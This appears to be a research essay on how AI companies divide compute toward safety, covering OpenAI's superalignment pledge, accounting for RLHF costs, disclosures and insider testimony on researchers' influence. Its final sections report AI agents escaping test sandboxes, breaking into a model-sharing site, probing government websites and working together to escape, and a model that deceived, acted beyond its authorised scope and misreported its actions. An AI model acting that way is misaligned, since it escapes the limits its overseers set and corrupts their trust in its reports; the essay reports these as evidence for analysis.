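AI companies spend more on computing than on people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Alignment researchers can't do much with a frontier model without chips, so how a company divides its computing ought to show its priorities better than headcount does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a specific share of its computing to alignment research. People have argued about that promise ever since, partly because nobody outside the company knows what counts toward it.

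### What OpenAI promised

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they would lead a new team to solve superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

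OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", though people often describe the pledge as a fifth of all its future computing. The pledged amount was fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total each time the company buys more chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work who said the company never explained how to calculate even this amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

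To see how far apart these are, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year and its total capacity then doubled annually. Over four years it would use 1,500 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

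The most generous reading of the pledge comes to about a twentieth of this hypothetical company's compute. The readings differ most in the first year, when they give 20%, 5% and 1%, and the team lasted less than a year.

OpenAI stated the purpose of its 20% compute pledge more clearly than the amount. Leike and Sutskever called their team the "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, through to deployment. They also wrote that RLHF wouldn't scale to superintelligence because it relies on people's ability to supervise the model, and that the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work to make models like ChatGPT safer. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that the 20% wasn't for ordinary RLHF on ChatGPT.

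### What the team received

Just after OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with it told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team had an ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

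Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case those events can't be the main explanation. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. In it, OpenAI denies the researchers' belief that the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but doesn't address the 1–2% figure.

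The two reports aren't fully independent, because the team had only about 25 members left at the end and some of them may have been sources for both. The pledge was a share of the compute secured by July 2023, while the 1–2% seems to be a share of the compute OpenAI had while the team was running. If capacity had doubled after July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is not far below the 5%-a-year reading. Neither report gives a figure close to 20% a year.

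The remaining, third reading is that nearly all the compute arrives at the end. This fits everything the sources said about the team's allocation, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reply counts against this reading, since if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, she could much more easily have told him that.

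The pledge was useful to OpenAI regardless of how much computing the team received. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers may have stayed at the company for computing that never came, which bears on the displacement argument.

### How the pledge got wider

In a letter dated July 22, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their wording was looser than the original commitment, since it mentioned neither superintelligence nor compute secured by a certain date. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

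Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes in a letter to the senators and wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" (NDTV, 2024).

| Source of the wording | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of the compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | "Multi-year" |
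| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

Kwon was partly right about the original pledge, since OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute. But those teams were all meant to work on the same problem, whereas "safety efforts" covers much that has nothing to do with superintelligence, such as stopping ChatGPT from helping with scams. Altman's version also sounds more generous than the 2023 pledge because he left out the date that fixed the amount.

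None of these documents shows OpenAI counting RLHF toward the 20%, though the 2024 wording allows it. Counting it would also have been close to how OpenAI already used the word "alignment." According to AIwire, the company's alignment research before the new team had three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. Someone who read the first pillar literally could count most of ChatGPT's post-training as alignment.

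Altman has since made the boundary vaguer. Tech Brew quotes his remark to The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The Decoder reports that in the same interviews he defended his changing commitments by citing how quickly the field changes. That is a fair defence of revising a promise, but it is hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter, which presented the broad version as what OpenAI had meant all along.

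### The same company at 2% and at 20%

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute. It uses 15 for post-training, 3 for testing its models and filtering their output, and 2 for dedicated alignment research. The other 80 go to pretraining, other experiments and serving customers.

If post-training counts as safety, the company's safety share is 20%. If only dedicated alignment research counts, the share is 2%. Someone who adds testing and filters to the research but leaves out post-training gets 5%. The company has done exactly the same things in each case. (The resemblance to OpenAI's 20% and The New Yorker's 1–2% is deliberate, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did its sums this way.)

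The reported share also depends on the total used. Suppose 40 of the 80 remaining units serve customers, and the company reports safety as a share of research and development only. The total falls to 60, so the same three definitions give 33%, 3% and 8%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. So even if OpenAI had labelled all of those final runs as safety, including pretraining, they would have made up at most about 10% of that year's research compute spending. To reach 20% by relabelling, a company would also have to count many of the experiments behind its post-training.

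A team's share of a company's computing resources also depends on the unit of measurement. Denain and Wu measure money, and they warn that experiments usually get fewer calculations out of a chip than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A share of spending can therefore overstate the share of calculations. A share of chips can also overstate the share of computing power if the chips are old. If a team has 2% of a company's chips, but they run at half the average speed, it has about 1% of the computing power.

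### Why one training run won't divide

Accountants call a cost joint when one process yields two products, as when a farmer feeds a sheep for both wool and meat. The cost of post-training is joint too. A single run can teach a model to write better code and to refuse to help with a poisoning, and both lessons change the same parameters. Often a single preference rewards both helpfulness and safety, as when someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child and a rater prefers the answer that gives the range on the label and says when to call a doctor.

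Suppose a run that made a model only helpful would take 12 units, a run that made it only harmless would take 6, and a run that does both takes 15. The combined run saves 3 units because either kind of training has to get the model to follow instructions first. Write $c_H$, $c_S$ and $c_{HS}$ for the three costs. There are several respectable ways to work out safety's part of the 15:

| Method | Calculation | Safety's part |
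|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of adding safety | $c_{HS} - c_H = 15 - 12$ | 3 |
| Average of the extra cost and the separate cost | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c_{HS} - c_H) + c_S\right]$ | 4.5 |
| In proportion to the separate costs | $c_{HS} \times \dfrac{c_S}{c_H + c_S}$ | 5 |
| Cost of a separate safety run | $c_S$ | 6 |

The second method is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. No method in the table gives 15. A company that counts the whole run as safety spending assigns none of the run's cost to helpfulness.

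Only the extra cost matters to the charge of safety-washing, since the company would have paid for the rest anyway. On that basis, the invented company spends 8 units on safety: 3 on extra training, 3 on testing and filters, and 2 on research. Even this may be too high, because a bank doesn't want a customer-service bot that insults people, so a company with no interest in safety would still have paid for some of the same training and filters.

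Moving safety researchers into core research teams, which Holmes thought might be a good idea, also makes safety spending harder to measure. A researcher who shares a team's chips and works on its training runs may not have a separate budget for anyone to report.

#### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta once separated part of the cost, though for technical reasons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how they built the chat version of that model. Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and they thought a single reward model would struggle to judge both. So they collected separate comparisons for each and trained two reward models, then combined the scores by a rule:

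$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores. If somebody asks for a bread recipe and the answer scores 0.9 for safety, the rule uses the helpfulness score. If the answer scores 0.1 for safety, the rule uses 0.1, regardless of how helpful the recipe is.

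Meta could have reported what it spent on safety comparisons, training the safety reward model and adversarial testing. These costs weren't entirely separate from spending on helpfulness, because about a tenth of the safety reward model's training data concerned helpfulness. The two couldn't be separated once reinforcement learning began, because a single combined score was used to update a single model.

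One of Meta's experiments comes close to directly measuring the extra cost of safety tuning. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. With more safety examples, the model handled risky prompts much better and its average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but it refused more harmless requests. Other companies could run the same comparison on a small model to estimate roughly how much of their tuning is for safety.

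### The case for counting tuning

The companies have a good argument for including tuning in the total, because it prevents harm. When asked to answer using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes RLHF with an extra reward for refusing the right requests, and says the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Training that stops a chatbot from encouraging or affirming self-harm is safety work in the ordinary sense, even if it also protects sales.

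A definition that counts only separate teams and filters could also make a company that builds caution into its model look worse than one that trains carelessly and adds a filter. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described safety and capabilities as integrated in May 2024, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities" in posts that Kahn quotes.

This is a better argument for classifying tuning as safety work than for counting it toward a superintelligence pledge that was meant to fund work on problems RLHF couldn't solve. Spending is also a poor guide to how much harm a company prevents. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used very little compute compared with GPT-3's pretraining, yet it helped make the model more truthful.

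### What companies disclose now

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't commit the company to spending any particular portion of its budget on safety.

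The amended November filing added much financial detail. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, highlights third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, compute commitments of $895.4 billion and new text about AI safety. One percent of those commitments is about $9 billion, so the difference between a 2% share for safety and a 20% share would be about $160 billion. Investors can't tell from the total which share is closer, because it doesn't separate training a model from running it for customers, let alone one kind of training from another.

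In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the October version of the prospectus closely and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to make its safety spending look large to the public and small to its shareholders, so neither audience should take its impression at face value.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they spent on research computing. Epoch AI used their documents, along with press reports on Anthropic, to divide each company's expenses into staff, research compute, compute for serving customers, and other costs. Safety isn't a separate category. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and that share offerings have been the best source so far.

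In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, and that AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

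The 6% is a share of research computing. If Anthropic still divided its money as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, that would come to about 3.6% of all the company's computing and 2.5% of its total expenses. The 6% isn't directly comparable with The New Yorker's 1–2% for OpenAI, because it covers a company's safety work, while the 1–2% covers a single team and is a share of a different total. The 6% also covers only one week, and starting a big training run can lower safety's share for that week even if no safety project is cut. Using the 6% to judge the argument about RLHF would also require knowing how much of Claude's post-training it includes.

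Still, the 6% is an estimate of computing Anthropic had already used, whereas OpenAI's 20% was a promise. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like the 6% figure.

#### System cards and the AI Safety Index

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe the effects of safety training in far more detail than its cost. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) lists RLHF among the measures that made the model safer. Its card for GPT-5 (2025) covers made-up facts, flattery and answers to health questions in the same chapter as jailbreaks and deception. The grouping is defensible, since all of these can hurt people. But counting the whole chapter as safety work would include a good deal of ordinary product improvement, because customers would pay for more accurate answers even if nobody worried about deceptive AI.

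For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. No indicator is specifically for safety spending or safety's share of compute. The index does cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers, and the panel judges both by what companies can show they have done.

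| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |

The two right-hand columns show roughly the distinction that is missing from the accounts. The indicators for current harms include benchmarks of how safely models answer, and good tuning directly improves those scores. Existential safety covers a company's strategy and research for keeping control of much more capable systems. All three companies do better on current harms than on existential safety, as critics of RLHF would expect. This is weak support for the critics, because controlling such systems is also a harder problem, and a company could spend generously on it and still earn a D.

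The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. It concludes that companies' commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge fits that pattern, though unusually, it included a number that someone could in principle check.

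### What a usable disclosure would separate

A company could report joint costs without pretending to divide them exactly. It would give post-training a line of its own and add an estimate of the extra cost of safety, from experiments like Meta's. The invented company's report would then look like this:

| Use of compute | Units |
|---|---|
| Post-training that customers would pay for anyway | 12 |
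| Extra post-training for safety | 3 |
| Testing, filters and monitoring | 3 |
| Research on supervising models that people can't easily check | 2 |
| Serving customers | 40 |
| Pretraining and all other research | 40 |

A reader who thinks all tuning is safety work can add up the first four lines and get 20%. A sceptic can use only the fourth line, and someone who cares mainly about what the company does beyond its commercial interest can start from the second. These readers would agree on what the company did, though they would still disagree about which figure matters.

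The report should cover a full year and count the computing that teams actually used, since a budget doesn't help a team whose requests for chips are refused. It should also adjust for the age of the hardware. The first line would be the hardest to check, because only the company knows what it would have trained without any concern for safety, and it has an interest in moving computing from that line to the second. Outside evaluators with access to training records could at least look at the experiments behind the estimate.

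OpenAI could show whether it has kept its compute pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, how much it has used for superintelligence alignment since then, and which projects it counted in that figure.

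## Insider testimony and company decisions: did researchers gain influence?

Even exact figures for safety computing wouldn't show whether alignment researchers can change what a company does. Defenders of RLHF think they can, and they have a mechanism in mind. RLHF made alignment researchers necessary to products that earn money, and a company has to give the people it needs some say in what it builds and releases. (Christiano's defence rests mainly on what the work taught the field, so it could survive even if this claim is false.)

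"Some say" can mean very different amounts of power:

1. Managers consult the researchers, or ask them to complete a review, and can then ignore the answer.
2. The researchers can delay a release until somebody fixes a problem they found.
3. The researchers help set strategy, including whether the company trains a bigger model at all, whose money it takes and when it would stop.

People worried about human extinction care most about influence over company strategy, which is the kind of influence that skill at RLHF is least likely to bring. A company may need its RLHF researchers, and they may be able to refuse to release a flawed model, but that doesn't usually give them a say in whether the company expands.

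This kind of bargaining power also fades, because a company depends most on its RLHF specialists while few other people know the method. By 2024, so many researchers were publishing on RLHF that a company could hire ordinary machine-learning engineers to do the work. So if researchers gain influence by being needed, OpenAI's alignment researchers should have had the most influence between about 2022 and 2024.

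### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike's experience is close to an ideal test of whether RLHF's commercial success gave researchers influence at OpenAI. He had helped develop both RLHF and InstructGPT and had become the company's head of alignment, so if anyone gained influence from that success, he should have.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, explaining publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.

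Leike's complaint was about strategy. The leadership evidently consulted him, since he had the chance to argue with them, but he kept losing, including over chips for his team. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes, illustrates the difference between being consulted and having influence. In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from a newspaper that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike wrote to Altman and urged him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval.

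Leike had reasons to be pessimistic, since he had just lost a long dispute and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month. But he had seen the leadership's decisions firsthand, and other people who knew his team gave reporters similar accounts of its resources. He also ended his message by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them to change its culture, so he apparently thought they had some influence.

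In at least one case from this period, a safety review also failed to delay a release. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a review that OpenAI required, so the review was in practice only advisory. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the requirement "just was kind of completely ignored". Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the breach, and one director learned of it from an employee who pulled her aside after a meeting.

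### Rosie Campbell in court

Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which alleges that they abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in Oakland in May 2026, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and she said the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's firing and return in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

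On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She conceded that commercial AI products need it, but said that for OpenAI it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

That exchange matters because OpenAI's defence depended on the link between money and its mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. That is a strong point if the mission is to build such a system. But if the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits people, whoever builds it, policy work like Campbell's might serve it with a tiny fraction of the computing power.

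Campbell made other admissions that help OpenAI. She told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety, which makes her more credible because Musk's side had called her as a witness. She had also signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's reinstatement, because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

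The letter is some of the best evidence that AI researchers and engineers can affect company strategy. OpenAI's staff were so valuable that the prospect of losing them helped reverse the board's decision within days. But most of them disagreed with the board's safety faction, and they used their influence to restore a chief executive whom Sutskever, the other leader of Superalignment, had just voted to remove.

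Campbell worked on policy, so she could see where the company was heading and what happened to her own team, but she was not well placed to judge whether the people doing RLHF could hold back a model. Musk's interests affected which witnesses his lawyers called more than how honest those witnesses were. He owns a competitor, and Altman testified that Musk had once wanted to control OpenAI, so Musk's lawyers had no reason to call an alignment researcher who was content there.

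They also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour for his expert opinion on non-profits. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board couldn't accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was responding to a hypothetical, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman skipped a review.

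### Altman's "vibes"

Altman knows more than any of these witnesses about who makes decisions at OpenAI. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", and he was vague when the reporters pressed him on what safety work would continue. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", an exchange Tech Brew also recounts.

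Chief executives have good reason to sound committed to safety, so Altman's indifference is more informative than a promise would have been. It suggests that safety researchers of the older kind, who worry about extinction, had little influence on strategy by the spring of 2026. However, the representative may not have known the term.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon objected to this picture. He wrote that the alignment team, which he belonged to, was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He added that when the company dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the team's function. He listed the current work as looking for deceptive behaviour, getting models to confess, and supervising their written reasoning, and thought it addressed existential safety as much as Superalignment ever had. Mowshowitz agrees that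 OpenAI does a lot of alignment work, but he considers most of it useful for present-day systems and doubts that it will scale to superintelligence.

Even if roon is entirely right, he has described only resources, and a team can have plenty of chips without having a say in whether the company trains its next model.

Older evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders listen when researchers might quit. Years before ChatGPT, executives discussed a plan to play national governments against one another for funding. Jack Clark, the policy director, said the aim was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would feel it had to pay. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman says the idea was never serious. Hedley, a former colleague, told The New Yorker that Altman always seemed more concerned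 about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. RLHF hadn't earned OpenAI anything yet, so the employees' leverage came from being hard to replace and willing to leave.

### What Anthropic's founders remember

In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its co-founders, Dario Amodei recalls that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". The language models he and his colleagues had at OpenAI weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback, so they built larger ones. Another founder adds, and Amodei agrees, that the scaling work took place in the safety team Amodei had started, partly because forecasts of AI progress might persuade people to take safety seriously.

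Some evidence from the time supports this motive, though people tend to remember their motives as respectable. Amodei told a reporter in 2019 that his group wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on.

Safety researchers influenced OpenAI's strategy about as deeply as anyone could, by helping to choose large language models as the thing to build. But they did this before RLHF had any commercial success, and the choice sped up progress in capabilities. This episode therefore doesn't show that researchers gained the power to slow development.

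In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating its first big investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with a rival and help it if the rival came closer to building AGI safely. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. Amodei had enough standing to get Altman to agree to his demands but couldn't make the agreement hold against an investor.

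Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company where they could make the rules. One recalls being reluctant to start a company and arguing for a long time for a non-profit devoted to safety research. The rule they are proudest of is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires the company to test each model against them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must stop the work unless stronger safety and security measures are ready. One founder says the policy aligns every team's incentives with safety because "if we don't make progress on safety, we're gonna block".

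The rule means that a product team needs the safety team's work before it can ship. RLHF was supposed to create the same dependence through the market, but a rule can also require work that customers would never pay for. Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, designed the scheme. He and Amodei first discussed the idea in late 2022, and Christiano developed it outside Anthropic because they thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a scheme that came from a competitor. Anthropic announced its version within a month or two of his. Christiano had real influence on strategy, although he had left OpenAI almost two years before that first discussion and no product depended on him. His influence came from the trust of Amodei, a former colleague who now ran a company.

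A company can also rewrite its own rule. The founders describe writing many drafts, and the *AI Safety Index* lists Anthropic among the companies that later weakened or dropped promises to pause.

Anthropic's founders say they have watched Mike Krieger, who ran the company's products, argue that a product shouldn't ship yet for safety reasons, while people deep in the safety organisation insisted on building practical things. They like this because they think a company goes wrong when each department defends one value and leaves the trade-offs to the chief executive. Critics of RLHF would read the same story as safety researchers adopting the goals of the business. The founders' conversation can't settle which reading is right, because the speakers were owners, the company published it, and they had little reason to mention any model released over the safety team's objections.

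### What Joe Carlsmith expected

Carlsmith's essay is less flattering to his new employer, Anthropic. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things outsiders can't, or can't do as well. It can set an example for testing, show the public credible evidence of danger, and support regulation from a position where politicians will listen. But he writes in a footnote that he is "wary of impact stories" in which Anthropic does such things when they would seriously hurt its business, and especially when they would cripple it. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

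Without the optimism, the influence claim is roughly that a safety researcher can expect to affect decisions while the company can afford safety measures. It leaves open whether anyone could stop the company when stopping would ruin it, and Carlsmith doesn't rely on anyone being able to.

Carlsmith wrote the essay in the weeks between leaving his previous job and starting at Anthropic, so he was forecasting his influence. He also stood to receive shares. One commenter objected that a person who helps evaluate Claude shouldn't lose a fortune if the evaluation comes out badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but said he would accept the equity for now, citing the money he could donate and his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee wrote that they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing internally for measures that would cost the company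 money. Someone reasonably replied that people don't notice everything that sways them. The exchange confirms that employees argue for costly measures, but gives no indication of how often they succeed.

Outsiders may never hear much from Carlsmith about his influence at Anthropic. His agreement with the company lets him write freely about AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he needs approval to write specifically about his work there, including the decisions he is most likely to influence.

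### OpenAI pauses twice and shelves a model

Decisions are better evidence than testimony, and 2026 produced several in which companies gave something up.

| Announced in 2026 | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models; early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
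| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training again | An agent got out of its test environment; others probed government websites |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly on two alignment tests |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety at the same time. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities as background. It lists alignment research and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning among the remedies.

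OpenAI paused training again five weeks later, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, gives more detail. On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the network filtering around its sandbox and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's alignment monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers got the alert three minutes later. Instead of resuming the training run, the company decided to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task.

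Alignment work clearly affected what OpenAI built here. A monitor of the kind its alignment researchers develop caught the escape, and the company abandoned a training run. The agent had escaped even though the training reward already penalised this sort of escape. The researchers became more important because rewarding good behaviour, as RLHF does, hadn't been enough.

Three days after the second pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to its researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain also reported high levels of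 deception and said the model would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

This is the best evidence that alignment researchers can delay a release. They ran tests, the model failed, and a launch planned for October didn't happen. It is less clear that they could have delayed it against opposition from someone powerful. Beaumont reports that Altman was himself calling for a slowdown, so Jain may not have had to overrule anyone.

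OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines suggest, because customers waited only a month or so longer for an upgrade. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to power ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, but customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The model's faults, doing things users hadn't authorised and then misdescribing them, would also have put customers off, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

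OpenAI had other reasons to slow down that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting at which Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. The meeting followed viral warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about agents that had worked together to escape their sandboxes. Demand for Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers. AI executives were also due at the White House the day after OpenAI shelved the model.

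The former researchers in that account gained influence by leaving and speaking in public. Their years inside the companies probably made people listen. This kind of influence is very different from a company deferring to researchers because its product depends on them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had its own escapes to deal with. The Beijing newspaper reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of badly isolated test environments run by outside partners. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and suspending non-essential training. Critics of RLHF complain that companies turn safety researchers into product staff, and here a company did the reverse on a considerable scale. (Reliability is also a product feature, so some of the 150 may have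 gone on doing fairly similar work.)

Anthropic's bigger decision was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

Amodei runs the company, so a safety researcher had influence over strategy. He helped invent RLHF, but he got his power by founding a company. His example shows what an alignment researcher can do as chief executive, but not whether one on the staff could have obtained the same six weeks from an unwilling chief executive.

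The six-week delay to the training run may also have done little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, presumably in part because Anthropic's other research and everyone else's would continue in the meantime.

That figure comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong by a few days in either direction. It also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hoped for, which was time to improve its security and alignment before training a stronger system. If the company uses the six weeks well, the model will be safer, even if it arrives at nearly the same time. The decision might also persuade other companies to wait. In an interview that one of Carlsmith's commenters quotes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks that in uncertain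 cases, the choice should depend largely on how people are more likely to react if a company stops and announces that its AI isn't safe. The public may demand regulation, or people may laugh and carry on racing.

### RLHF, pressure or stronger models?

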